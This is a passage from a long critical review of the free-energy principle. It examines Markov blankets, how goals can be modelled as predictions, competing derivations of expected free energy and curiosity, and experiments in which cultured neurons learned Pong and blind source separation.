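| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flux of both chemicals | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |

Taking flux into account increased the dependence between the inside and the outside by 73 per cent. Pearson attributes this to flux being a collider, a common effect of two causes. For example, if flux were simply the concentration inside minus the concentration outside, a flux of 5 would mean that 12 inside implies 7 outside and 15 inside implies 10 outside, even if the two concentrations were otherwise unrelated. The concentrations at the boundary are not a collider, and taking them into account lowered the dependence, but only by 19 per cent.

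Pearson then asked whether a thicker boundary would work. He accounted for the flux and a band of the surrounding chemicals, and measured how much the inside still depended on what lay beyond the band. For comparison, he did the same with equal-sized disks in places without spots.

| Remaining dependence (nats) | No band | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
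| Disks without spots | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The negative values are estimation errors around zero. A spot has a radius of about 21 pixels, so a band roughly one radius thick made the inside and the outside at least approximately independent. This supports the defenders' expectation that local interactions produce weak blankets. But the empty disks also had weak blankets, and needed a thinner band. In this system any region of the chemical field has a weak blanket, so having one does not distinguish a spot from a gap between spots.

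Pearson used very coarse averages for the inside and outside. Averaging can only hide dependence between the two sides, so with the same outlines and flux, a full description of both would show at least as much dependence. The description of the boundary is a more serious limit. Two numbers for flux, or two for concentration, leave out most of what happens along the edge of a spot, and a fuller record might separate the two sides better. Pearson therefore claims only that none of the thin boundaries he tried is a blanket, not that the spots have none. His simulation also has no random fluctuations while it runs, and the test concerns single moments, so the result does not affect the path-based version of the principle.

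Pearson also chose a generative model for the spots and computed their variational free energy. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose as a spot approached division and then fell. A much simpler measure, the difference between a spot's profile and that of an average spot, followed almost the same course, with a correlation of 0.93, so the rise and fall is weak evidence that a spot monitors its own condition. The equations for the two chemicals contain no terms for beliefs or for the quantities in the model. This supports the worry of Raja and colleagues, because Pearson obtained a well-behaved free energy from a system that showed no other sign of inference.

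### Boundaries that move

Pearson chose his boundaries by hand, whereas Beck and Ramstead designed an algorithm to find boundaries. It receives measurements of many small elements over time and labels each element at each moment as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. An element cannot go from the object to the environment without first belonging to the boundary. A few large-scale variables summarise each group, and the object's variables and the environment's can affect each other only through the boundary's. The algorithm favours the labelling that gives the simplest account of how the whole system behaves.

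Because the labels can change, the boundary can move through matter. When Beck and Ramstead trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames burning along a fuse, it labelled the burning zone as the object and the front and back of that zone as the boundary. In 2013, Friston had given a candle flame as an example of something without a blanket, and critics had cited flames as counterexamples to the whole approach.

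Another test used Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide. An earlier method with fixed labels picked out an object centred on the middle ball, whatever the balls were doing. The new algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on. In a simulated cell, the algorithm distinguished the membrane from the nucleus and gave the membrane a new label after it grew rotating, tail-like structures.

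These results answer the objection that a Markov blanket cannot belong to something that moves or replaces its material. The method also does not need a steady state, because it works with paths. It helps with one of the enactive objections, since the description of an organism still holds when molecules enter and leave it. It is less helpful with a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly. Although the labels can change, the user sets the number of large-scale variables in advance, and the laws that govern them stay the same.

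The algorithm's model assumes that object and environment interact only through the boundary, and the algorithm looks for the division that best fits this assumption. It therefore does not test whether a system has a blanket, and it can identify odd objects. When Beck and Ramstead applied it to a single point moving around a Lorenz system, it labelled the point "object" on one side of the pattern and "environment" on the other. With a burning fuse, it sometimes identified the burnt part as the object, although the burning zone scored better on its measure of fit.

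Beck and Ramstead value the labels for compressing data and improving predictions, and do not claim that they have metaphysical significance. However, this version of the algorithm assumes that the large-scale variables obey linear laws, and it is not yet reliable for prediction. Their rule for choosing among blankets therefore favors those that give an observer a good description. It selects flames and swinging balls as readily as cells, so it would need a further condition to single out agents.

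### Which steps hold

The derivation has fared differently for states and for paths.

| Step | States, at a steady state | Whole paths |
|---|---|---|
| Inside and outside are independent given the blanket | Exactly, only with restrictions on circulation; perhaps approximately in large systems with local interactions | Yes, if each part has separate noise and no blanket variable responds directly to both sides |
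| The most likely interior stands for one belief about the outside | In many linear systems with enough internal variables | A conjecture for nonlinear systems |
| The most likely interior has the lowest free energy | Yes, if the belief is the exact posterior by definition | Yes, on the same condition |
| The actual interior behaves like the most likely one | On average | Closely, if random fluctuations are very small |

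A boundary alone therefore doesn't guarantee inference, even when the theory is applied to paths. The free-energy step follows from the definition of the belief, but we can measure whether the interior varies with the blanket in the required way and how far fluctuations drive the interior from its most likely path.

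## Can predictions stand in for wants?

Even if we can read a system's internal states as inference about its surroundings, inference alone gives the system no obvious reason to act. Someone can know where the food is and not want it. Active inference treats goals as a kind of prediction. The animal choosing between open ground and a bush has a preferred distribution that gives food a probability of 0.8, and it acts to make its observations match that distribution. Proponents add that curiosity needs no separate motive, because a system that minimises expected free energy already seeks information. Critics dispute both this account of goals and the claim about curiosity.

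### The dark room

A brain whose only aim was low surprisal could apparently succeed by finding a dark, silent room and staying there, but real animals don't do this. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. They reply that surprisal depends on the model, and that evolution has given most animals models under which a long stay in a dark room is improbable.

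The objection and the reply rely on different probabilities. For an animal that has just spent a second in the dark, the probability that the next second will also be dark may be 0.999, a surprisal of 0.001 nats. But the animal's model may give a whole day in the dark a probability of only 0.01, a surprisal of 4.6 nats. By the second measure the animal should leave, unless it is something like a cave fish, whose model makes darkness probable.

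This removes the contradiction by putting the motive for leaving into the model. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) restated the objection and argued that the usual reply makes the theory too flexible. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will, then they also eat, marry and give to charity because they predict that they will, and the prediction explains very little.

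Two replies appeared in the same year. *Controlled optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, defends the idea that organisms optimistically predict that they will be in conditions that suit them, and then act to make this true. *Curious inferences*, by Seth, Millidge, Buckley and Tschantz, emphasises that an agent minimising expected free energy would leave the room to find out what is outside. The first reply needs an account of why some predictions are optimistic and stay that way. The second works only if curiosity follows from the free-energy principle, and three of its four authors were then publishing an argument that it does not follow in any simple way.

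### Does the reply explain too much?

The worry about emptiness has a mathematical basis. Under the complete class theorem, any behaviour is optimal for some combination of prior beliefs and preferences. Da Costa and colleagues present a similar generality as an advantage, because it lets researchers rewrite other theories of behaviour as active inference and compare their assumptions. That is useful, but a framework that can describe every behaviour doesn't explain why an animal behaves one way and not another.

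Expected utility theory has the same problem, since an economist can choose utilities to fit almost any single decision. The theory becomes testable when the economist keeps those utilities fixed and uses them to predict further decisions. Active inference can make such predictions too. Suppose an animal has nothing left to learn, and chooses an option that yields food 90 per cent of the time over one that yields it half the time, with odds of 1.74 to 1. If the scores have no extra weighting, this implies a preferred probability of 0.8 for food. The same preference predicts odds of 2 to 1 when the better option always yields food, so the model would be wrong if the animal then chose that option ten times as often as the other.

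This defends particular models of particular animals, but not the general claim that animals do what they predict, because a researcher whose model failed could always replace the preferences and keep the claim.

### Beliefs and desires

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a shopping list with the list a detective makes while following the shopper. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct the list. If the shopper has written "butter", the shopper should change what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should change when it fails to fit the world, and a desire should not. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, and Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, doubt that a theory built from predictions alone can account for this difference.

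Suppose an animal learns its preferred distribution by counting outcomes, and starts with 8 searches that found food and 2 that did not. This gives food a preferred probability of 0.8. In a bad season it then finds food in only 2 of 10 searches. The counts are now 10 and 10, so the preferred probability falls to 0.5 and the animal no longer prefers eating to going without. After a few more failures it would prefer hunger. A bad season should lower the animal's estimate of the food supply without reducing its appetite. Some simulations let agents learn their preferences by counting, so designers face this problem in practice.

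One solution is to make some predictions very hard to revise. With starting counts of 8,000 and 2,000, the same bad season would lower the preferred probability only to 0.799. But resistance to revision is not the same as desire. People are certain that they will die, but most don't want to, and someone who buys a lottery ticket wants to win without expecting to. A single scale of confidence cannot represent both cases.

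Another solution is to use two distributions. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, propose that an agent has one generative model of what is likely to happen and a biased copy that represents what it wants to happen. They point out that an agent with only the biased model would have trouble making the accurate predictions it needs to get what it wants. Champion and colleagues keep their "target" and "forecast" distributions separate for a related reason.

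Champion and colleagues also prove that a careless mixture of the two makes desire collapse into belief. Let p be the agent's ordinary model and p\* its preferred distribution. Suppose that both have the same likelihood, p(o | s), and also the same posterior, p(s | o). Bayes' theorem then gives

p(s) / p(o) = p\*(s) / p\*(o)

for every state and observation. The ratio p(s) / p\*(s) must therefore be the same for every state, and since both distributions add up to 1, they are identical. An animal that thought a drought likely would have to prefer a drought. Champion and colleagues find this pair of assumptions in an older derivation and say that more recent presentations avoid it.

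Once the preferred distribution is separate from the forecast, there seems little reason to call it a prediction. It serves as a utility function, and we can convert any finite list of utilities, u(o), into such a distribution by making p\*(o) proportional to e^u(o). For example, utilities of 1.386 for food and 0 for no food become probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

The conversion does add one commitment, a fixed scale for utilities. In expected utility theory that scale is arbitrary, so doubling every utility doesn't change any choice. In expected free energy, preferences and information are measured in the same unit. If the utility of food doubles, its preferred probability rises to 0.941, while the bush still offers 0.693 nats of information, so learning counts for less relative to eating. Researchers can test whether an animal trades food against information at a stable rate.

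The claim that goals are predictions applies most literally to movement. Even there, because of sensory attenuation, the brain treats the prediction of a raised arm differently from an ordinary belief. For choices about the future, "prediction" is closer to a label for preferences written as probabilities.

Klein accepts that the free-energy principle might escape the dark-room problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is not literally true. He suggests that real animals may have many kinds of motivational states, some of which depend on the body and its surroundings, and that all could be consistent with the principle. On this view, a biologist would still have to discover what makes a particular animal eat.

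### Where preferences come from

In most simulations the designer chooses the preferences. Defenders of the principle usually explain animals' preferences by appealing to evolution and development. An animal whose model gave starvation a high probability would have left few descendants, so today's animals have models in which being fed is normal. This history is reasonable, but it works equally well for any theory in which animals inherit their drives.

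The physical versions of the theory offer a more ambitious answer. In the path paper, Friston and colleagues derive a particle's preferences from the overall probability of its sensory paths, averaged over everything it might do, so the sensations it prefers are the ones it typically has. Da Costa and colleagues likewise derive both preferences and predictions from one distribution. A prediction is the probability of an outcome given a particular action, and a preference is the probability of the same outcome before the action is specified.

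Preferences of this kind need no designer, but they are not quite what we ordinarily mean by wants. Suppose someone who is trying to give up smoking still smokes on 90 per cent of evenings. On this account they prefer to smoke, because smoking is the more probable outcome given how they behave. Economists sometimes draw the same conclusion from behaviour, but it does not account for the person's wish to stop.

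The account also excludes the animal in the running example. Both of its actions yield food half the time, so the average is 0.5 whichever it tends to choose, and it could not have a preferred probability of 0.8. More generally, a system could not prefer to do better than it usually does. Averaging over healthy members of the species would allow such a preference, but the theorist would again need a way to tell which members are healthy.

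Champion and colleagues also caution that what a system prefers need not be what its model makes probable. The two distributions might coincide once the system has settled into a steady state, but a system using active inference is not always in one.

### The free energy of the future

Millidge and colleagues reconstruct the argument behind the claim about curiosity. A system that minimises free energy has prior beliefs about which policies it will pursue. If it did not expect to choose policies that minimise free energy in the future, it would choose others, and so would not be a system that minimises free energy. It must therefore favour policies with low future free energy. Proponents equated this future free energy with expected free energy, which contains an information-gain term, so curiosity seemed to follow.

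Millidge and colleagues accept the general form of the argument and question the identification. They think a natural extension of variational free energy should keep two of its properties. It should measure the divergence between the belief after an observation and the generative model, and it should never be lower than the surprisal that the system can expect. They propose the free energy of the future, shown here above expected free energy:

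FEF(π) = E_q[ln q(s | o, π) − ln p\*(o, s)]

G(π) = E_q[ln q(s | π) − ln p\*(o, s)]

The formulas differ only in their first terms. The free energy of the future uses the belief that the system would have after the observation, and expected free energy uses the belief it has beforehand. Subtracting one from the other gives

FEF(π) − G(π) = E_q[ln q(s | o, π) − ln q(s | π)]

which is the expected information gain. Expected free energy is therefore the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity is there by construction.

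The running example shows how much depends on this term. Suppose we write the biased model as p\*(o, s) = p\*(o) q(s | o, π), as Millidge and colleagues do. The beliefs about the state then cancel, leaving only the expected cost, −E_q[ln p\*(o)], in the free energy of the future. Both actions yield food half the time, so both score 0.916. The odds in favour of the bush fall from 2:1 to even, and the animal no longer prefers to learn.

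Millidge and colleagues say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because it penalizes information gain just as variational free energy penalizes complexity. In this example, though, the animal is only indifferent to searching the bush. The change in belief adds 0.693 nats, but searching also makes the outcome easier to account for, which subtracts exactly 0.693 nats.

They also object that expected free energy is a poor guide to future surprisal. It is usually lower than the expected surprisal, except when the agent's approximate beliefs are so poor that their error exceeds the information gain. A policy can therefore lower its score by widening this gap. The bush scores 0.223, for example, but the animal's expected surprisal there is still 0.916, the same as on open ground.

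Their own proposal is the free energy of the expected future, the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants:

FEEF(π) = E_q[ln q(o, s | π) − ln p\*(o, s)]

This lets one quantity serve for both perception and planning. When an observation arrives, the average over possible observations disappears and the formula becomes ordinary variational free energy with a biased model. Millidge and colleagues also say that the formula keeps the information-gain term, so an agent using it would explore just as an agent using expected free energy does.

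In the running example it doesn't. With the same biased model, the formula reduces to risk, the divergence between predicted and preferred observations, which is 0.223 for both actions. The formula still contains the information gain, but it also contains a second term that favours states in which observations are uncertain. Millidge and colleagues describe this second term as an additional incentive to explore. It gives the open ground an advantage of 0.693 nats, which cancels the attraction of the bush.

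Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that expected free energy can still be a good score for a robot or a good model of an animal. They also analyze only models with discrete time steps, and allow that a deeper connection may exist in continuous time. A rational agent can explore even without a special term for exploration. An animal that cares only about food, for example, still starts with the bush when it has two searches. Millidge and colleagues suspect that deriving optimal exploration would require connecting several time steps in this way and including learning, whereas the usual formulas score each step separately.

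### Deriving curiosity from physics

Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) had already offered a derivation for systems in a steady state, in which expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprisal of a system's future internal and active states. This doesn't contradict Millidge and colleagues, who compare expected free energy with the surprisal of observations. If a system's path leads to a state that minimises expected free energy, the system will converge to its steady state. The derivation assumes that this steady state exists, and the bound shows only that low expected free energy is sufficient for low surprisal, not that it is necessary.

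The path paper gives a stronger result, the expected free energy lemma. For a conservative particle, the expected free energy of a path of internal and active states equals that path's surprisal, so the most likely paths have the lowest expected free energy. Expected free energy also equals expected cost minus expected information gain. Friston and colleagues conclude that such particles look as if they seek both preferred sensations and information.

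The lemma requires that random fluctuations on the particle vanish. The particle's sensations then depend entirely on the outside world and its own actions, so the only ambiguity left is a constant that is the same for every path. Friston and colleagues say that the ambiguity term is "redundant" as a description of these particles. They keep it in applications so that an agent will seek out unambiguous situations and behave more like a conservative particle. That is a sensible design for a noisy agent, but the lemma doesn't show that noisy agents behave this way.

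Removing the randomness also changes what counts as learning. In the running example, searching open ground yields food half the time whichever bush bears fruit, and in the model this is due to chance. If nothing is left to chance, some hidden fact must decide the outcome, such as whether berries have fallen on the ground. Searching the ground then reveals that fact and provides 0.693 nats of information, the same amount as searching the bush. With the same preferences as before, the scores under each proposal are as follows.

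| Score | Open ground | Left bush | Odds in favour of the bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy, with chance outcomes on open ground | 0.916 | 0.223 | 2 to 1 |
| Free energy of the future | 0.916 | 0.916 | Even |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.223 | 0.223 | Even |
| Expected free energy, with a hidden cause for every outcome | 0.223 | 0.223 | Even |

In the last row, the animal still values information, but everything uncertain is equally informative. Friston and colleagues note that for conservative particles, the expected information gain reduces to the entropy of sensations given the action. The first row's preference for the bush therefore depends on a modeller's decision to treat one uncertainty as a fact to discover and the other as noise. An animal may well draw that distinction, but it has to come from the animal's model. Knowing which bush bears fruit is useful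 later, while knowing where one berry fell is not.

Da Costa and colleagues derive a related result by assuming that the agent and its environment follow a random process, that the number of possible paths is countable, and that the environment's path completely determines what the agent senses and does. They call an agent that meets the last condition "precise" and regard people and other large organisms as precise because classical mechanics governs them.

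The core of the derivation is short. If the path of the environment, s, determines the action, a, then p(s) = p(s | a) p(a) for every path that leads to that action. It follows that

ln p(s | a) − ln p(s) = −ln p(a)

The average of the left-hand side is the risk over states, with p(s) as the preferred distribution. Ambiguity is zero because the environment also determines what the agent senses. Expected free energy is therefore another way of writing how improbable the action is.

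A weather vane meets all three assumptions if we describe it day by day. Suppose the wind makes it point west on 80 per cent of days and east on the rest. Pointing west then has a risk of −ln 0.8 = 0.223, and pointing east has a risk of −ln 0.2 = 1.609. The softmax of the negative risks gives back the original probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. Da Costa and colleagues say they do not consider the agent's representations, so their result isn't meant to show that an agent plans. But if it holds for a weather vane, it can't show that curiosity is distinctive of agents either.

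This version also probably does not reward curiosity. Da Costa and colleagues describe a maze in which one of two arms contains a reward and the other a punishment, while a cue at the bottom reveals which is which. They say that staying in the middle is more ambiguous than fetching the cue. But ambiguity is the entropy of observations when the state is known, and an agent in the middle always observes that it is in the middle, so the ambiguity there is zero, as it is at the cue. A dark room also has no ambiguity, because the agent observes darkness whatever is happening outside. If risk concerns states, the score does not reward the agent for leaving the room to look.

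If risk is defined over observations, the score does reward gathering information, because it equals expected cost minus information gain. Champion and colleagues found no rigorous general justification for this version. They credit a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston with justifying the version that defines risk over states, but that justification assumes the agent will reach its preferred states. The two versions agree when each state produces its own distinct observation, as in a system without random fluctuations. They can differ when observations leave the state uncertain, and an agent has a reason to explore only when it is uncertain about something.

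### Adding curiosity as a prior

The planning agents of Nuijten and colleagues get their curiosity from epistemic priors in the generative model. De Vries and colleagues developed this approach in 2025, and Bert de Vries sets it out for engineers in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*. He uses two such priors:

p̃(π) = exp(H[q(s | π)])

p̃(s) = exp(−H[q(o | s)])

The first favours policies that leave many future states open, and the second favours states in which observations are predictable. De Vries concludes that choosing policies by expected free energy requires no principle beyond variational inference.

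The mathematics is correct, but the priors are unusual because they depend on the agent's current predictions as well as on what it knew beforehand. They also contain the result, as the running example shows. The first prior gives both actions the same weight, since neither changes which bush bears fruit. The second gives the open ground a weight of 0.5 and the bush a weight of 1, because the entropy of observations is ln 2 on open ground and zero at the bush. The 2 to 1 preference for the bush comes directly from these weights.

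De Vries also argues that exploration emerges without such priors when small agents combine into larger ones. If the small agents interact through their boundaries, work faster than the group as a whole and settle into a collective steady state, their fluctuations tend to average out. The group then responds almost deterministically, much like what Da Costa and colleagues call a precise agent, and any remaining uncertainty is about its environment. De Vries infers that the group will act to reduce this uncertainty. The weather vane is a counterexample to this inference, because it also responds almost deterministically to an uncertain environment but does not act to reduce the uncertainty.

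An engineer could also reverse the signs of the exponents in the two priors. The open ground would then have a weight of 2 and the bush a weight of 1. An agent minimising variational free energy by the same procedure would then choose the less informative action two-thirds of the time.

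## Neurons in a dish

In one experiment, neurons growing in a dish got better at a simple version of the video game Pong. *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025), an engineering paper, calls this experiment "tangible evidence that the FEP [free-energy principle] is a real, physical principle". In another, neurons learned to tell apart two hidden sources of electrical pulses. Both are good evidence that small networks of living neurons can learn without a conventional reward. Whether they are also evidence for the principle depends on what results would have counted against it.

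### Learning Pong without a reward

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew neurons from mouse embryos and human stem cells on arrays of tiny electrodes. Eight electrodes delivered pulses that represented the ball in a simulated game of Pong. The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which electrode was used, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. A computer compared the activity in two other parts of the culture and moved the paddle up or down, depending on which was more active.

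After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same burst of pulses for a tenth of a second. After a miss, they delivered pulses at random places and times for four seconds. Then, after a pause, the ball started moving again in a random direction.

A researcher would normally train a system like this by rewarding hits, but nobody knows what would act as a reward for a dish of neurons. The free-energy principle suggests using predictable input instead. If the network changes in ways that lower its surprisal, it should come to avoid activity that leads to unpredictable input. Hitting the ball keeps the input predictable, so the culture should learn to hit it.

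Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the last fifteen. Their main measure was the average number of hits before a miss.

| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Source of the sessions | Did play improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures | Yes (t = 6.15) |
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures | Yes (t = 10.44) |
| Neurons that received no information about the ball | 42 | 20 cultures | No |
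| Arrays with liquid but no cells | 80 | 6 arrays | No |
| Simulated random noise | 38 | 3 random seeds | No |

In the last fifteen minutes, both kinds of neuron did better than every control group, but the improvement was small. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, an essay on the blog Cognitive Wonderland, puts the average at 0.7 to 0.9 hits per rally before learning and 1.0 to 1.1 after. If the chance of a hit, p, is the same each time the ball arrives, the average is p/(1 − p). A rise from 0.8 to 1.05 then means the chance of a hit rose from 44 to 51 per cent. The human neurons also played worse at first than the arrays without cells, so part of their improvement only brought them up to the level of those arrays.

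The statistics make the result look more certain than it is. The reported probability of seeing such a large improvement in the human neurons by chance is about 4 in 10¹⁹, from a t-test that treats the 138 sessions as independent. But the sessions came from only 11 cultures, and sessions from the same culture probably resemble one another. The researchers did not randomise the experiments, and they knew which condition they were running. They also found no robust learning between sessions, and the cultures seemed to start again each time.

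### What the neurons were avoiding

In a follow-up with 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues changed what happened after a miss.

| Condition | After a miss | Did play improve during the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random pulses, then the ball restarts in a random direction | Yes |
| Silent | No pulses for the same time, then the ball restarts in a random direction | No |
| No feedback | The ball bounces off the wall and play continues | No |

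The silent group did not improve significantly, but by the end of the session it was playing better than the group without feedback. Kagan and colleagues point out that the groups' ranking matches how unpredictable things became after a miss. Random pulses are the least predictable outcome. Silence is less disruptive, though the ball still restarts in a random direction. Without feedback, a miss makes nothing less predictable. The silent condition also counts against the idea that the cultures were simply avoiding stimulation, since those in that condition could have got more silence by missing.

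However, the feedback after hits and misses differed in more than predictability. The pulses after a miss had twice the voltage of those after a hit, and Kagan and colleagues expected them to be strong enough to force neurons to fire. The rapid, synchronised burst after a hit might also have strengthened whichever connections had just been active. This would be Hebbian plasticity, in which connections between neurons that fire together grow stronger. Random pulses would instead break up the pattern of activity that led to the miss.

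Kagan and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that it may be how the cultures minimise free energy. According to the Cognitive Wonderland essay, a similar explanation is easier to understand without free energy. The two descriptions are compatible, but if plasticity is enough to predict the learning, the learning is not special evidence for the free-energy account. To distinguish the two explanations, experimenters could follow every miss with the same complicated, high-voltage pattern. Once the culture had learned the pattern, the pattern would no longer be surprising. It should then stop discouraging misses if its effect depends on unpredictability, but continue to discourage them if its effect depends on voltage.

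The researchers also measured the entropy of the neurons' responses as a stand-in for average surprisal. It rose after random pulses, as they had predicted, but it rose even higher after silence, although silence produced less learning. Kagan and colleagues reply, correctly, that entropy inside a culture need not match the unpredictability of its input, but this makes entropy a poor test of whether the culture is lowering its surprisal. Surprisal also depends on a generative model, and the study did not fit one to the cultures. Kagan and colleagues call the results supportive but not conclusive, and recommend that future work use such a model.

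Later work has mostly addressed other questions. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, from 2025, used the same Pong system to compare the cultures with deep reinforcement learning. Cortical Labs, the company behind the system, has since connected neurons to the shooting game Doom. According to the Cognitive Wonderland essay, a reinforcement-learning program reads the state of the game and stimulates the neurons through eight channels, and their activity selects one of seven actions. The company says that play kept improving after it stopped the program from learning, which suggests that the neurons learned something. But the essay's author found no test of how well the program would play without the neurons. Since rewards train the program that chooses the stimulation, the Doom project provides little evidence about learning without reward.

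### The dispute over "sentience"

The Pong paper concluded that the neurons displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Thirty scientists objected to that claim in a letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). When the Pong paper appeared, Professor Tara Spires-Jones had welcomed the experiment in a comment for the Science Media Centre, but described the neurons' behavior as "simple" circuit responses.

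Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant "sentience" in a modest, technical sense. Their original paper defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They compared this to the technical use of "surprise" for an improbable observation, and noted that researchers have identified at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They proposed that future papers include glossaries. They also acknowledged that their introduction had left out earlier work that Balci and colleagues identified.

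The reply makes clear that Kagan and colleagues were not claiming that the neurons feel anything, but a reader who sees only the title would not know that. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) avoids "sentience" because some writers use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad.

Which technical meaning applies matters more for the question of agency. The cultures plausibly meet the 2022 definition, since they adapt their responses to their input. But the later definition in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* requires them to plan from predicted sensations, and their improvement at Pong does not show that they do.

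### Separating two hidden sources

The source-separation experiment is a better test because the researchers committed to a generative model. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) stimulated cortical neurons from rat embryos through 32 electrodes. Two hidden sources each turned on or off at random every second. Half the electrodes copied source 1 with probability 0.75 and source 2 with probability 0.25, and the other half did the reverse. Separating the sources is a simple version of following one speaker in a noisy room.

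Someone who knew these probabilities could usually tell which sources were on easily. If only source 1 is on, about 12 of the first 16 electrodes and 4 of the others deliver a pulse. That pattern is about 43 million times as probable as it would be if only source 2 were on. Learning which electrodes go with which source is the hard part, because the neurons never receive either source by itself.

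Each culture received the same 256-second sequence of pulses in each of 100 sessions. Some groups of neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which are involved in many forms of learning, partly prevented this.

To derive a prediction, Isomura and colleagues modelled the activity, x, of each group of neurons as

dx/dt ∝ −ln(x / (1 − x)) + W o + h

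Here o is the set of pulses, W the strengths of the connections and h a term for the firing threshold. Activity x settles when ln(x / (1 − x)) equals W o + h. This has the same form as Bayes' theorem for a source that is either on or off, with x as the posterior probability that it is on. In a simpler case, a source is on half the time, and each of four electrodes delivers a pulse with probability 0.75 if it is on and 0.25 if it is off. Three pulses and one silence make the odds nine to one that the source is on. With the right connections and threshold, the activity settles at 0.9.

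Isomura and colleagues also used the same equation to predict learning. They integrated it to find a cost that the activity reduces, and showed that this cost matches variational free energy for a particular generative model. In that model, the connection strengths encode beliefs about how the sources produce pulses, and the threshold encodes the prior probability of each source. If the connections also change to reduce this cost, one can calculate how they will change. The researchers estimated the starting values from sessions 1 to 10, then predicted sessions 11 to 100 without using any more recorded responses.

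The error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4 per cent, and the model predicted more than 80 per cent of the responses in session 100. These are impressive results for a forecast that covers 90 sessions. However, the first figure is a squared error divided by the squared size of the strengths, so 4 per cent corresponds to a difference of about 20 per cent in the strengths themselves. If the strengths had changed by less than that during training, a forecast of no change would have done equally well. The researchers inferred the strengths from the neurons' responses instead of measuring them, so the forecast of the responses is the more direct test. Every session used the same sequence, however, so this forecast was not tested on new stimuli.

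Isomura and colleagues also used drugs to test their interpretation of the threshold. In the model, the network failed to learn to separate the sources when its prior for each was 0.8 or 0.2 instead of the correct 0.5. Bicuculline, which makes neurons more excitable, and diazepam, which makes them less so, had similar effects on the cultures. This fits the theory, but many other theories would also predict that neurons learn poorly when they are far from their normal level of excitability.

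It is harder to say what the Bayesian interpretation adds. The rule that Isomura and colleagues derive combines Hebbian plasticity with homeostatic plasticity, which keeps activity from growing or shrinking without limit. They argue that a simple Hebbian rule would fail at the task, and that the free-energy principle is needed to find the right balance between the two. But once the balanced rule is known, it makes the same predictions whether or not its variables represent beliefs, so no recording from the cultures could favour one reading over the other. An earlier study, *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, had already attributed this kind of learning to a modified form of Hebbian plasticity.

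*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, nonetheless describes the 2023 experiment as the most direct evidence yet that such networks perform variational Bayesian inference. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) repeated the two-source design on denser arrays and tracked both free energy and estimated integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole rather than as separate parts. In all these experiments the neurons had no influence on the pulses they received, so the results concern perception and learning. They do not show whether a culture models the consequences of its own actions.

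### A simulated culture

In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston and colleagues used a simulation to argue that the Pong cultures do model those consequences. The simulated agent received a Pong court as an image of 30 pixels. The ball moved diagonally by one pixel per step, and the agent could move a one-pixel-wide paddle left or right, or leave it still. Its model contained a repeating cycle of 40 hidden states and a separate variable for the paddle. At the start, it had no information about which images went with which states or what its actions did. After a miss, all the pixels became random.

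The agent learned by counting which images went with which hidden states, and chose its actions using expected free energy. Friston and colleagues tested it on an easy court and a wider, shallower one. They then gave it intended states, those in which the paddle hits the ball, and let it plan backwards from them.

| Agent | Court, in pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without intended states | 5 wide, 6 high | No hits for 150 steps, then rallies of up to 7 |
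| Without intended states | 8 wide, 4 high | Learning took about twice as long, and rallies reached 4 at most |
| With intended states | 8 wide, 4 high | Rallies of 4 to 6 after about a minute, and fluent play by about three minutes |

On the harder court, the paddle often has to travel further in less time. An agent that looks only a short way ahead notices too late that it will miss. Planning backwards from a hit rules out positions from which the paddle could not arrive in time, so the agent starts moving earlier.

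Friston and colleagues say the agent learns to hit the ball because misses are ambiguous, meaning that the image is unpredictable even when the hidden state is known. This explanation is incomplete if the agent has no preferences among images. Suppose each pixel is equally likely to be on or off after a miss. The ambiguity is then 30 × ln 2, or 20.8 nats. But with flat preferences, a completely unpredictable image has no risk, while a completely predictable one has a risk of 20.8 nats. Hits and misses therefore have the same expected free energy as long as the agent is certain of the hidden state. Noise is worse only when the agent is uncertain, because a random image gives it no information about where the ball is. An agent without preferences would then play Pong out of curiosity, and its behaviour would depend on the information-gain term that Millidge and colleagues think the free-energy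 principle does not justify.

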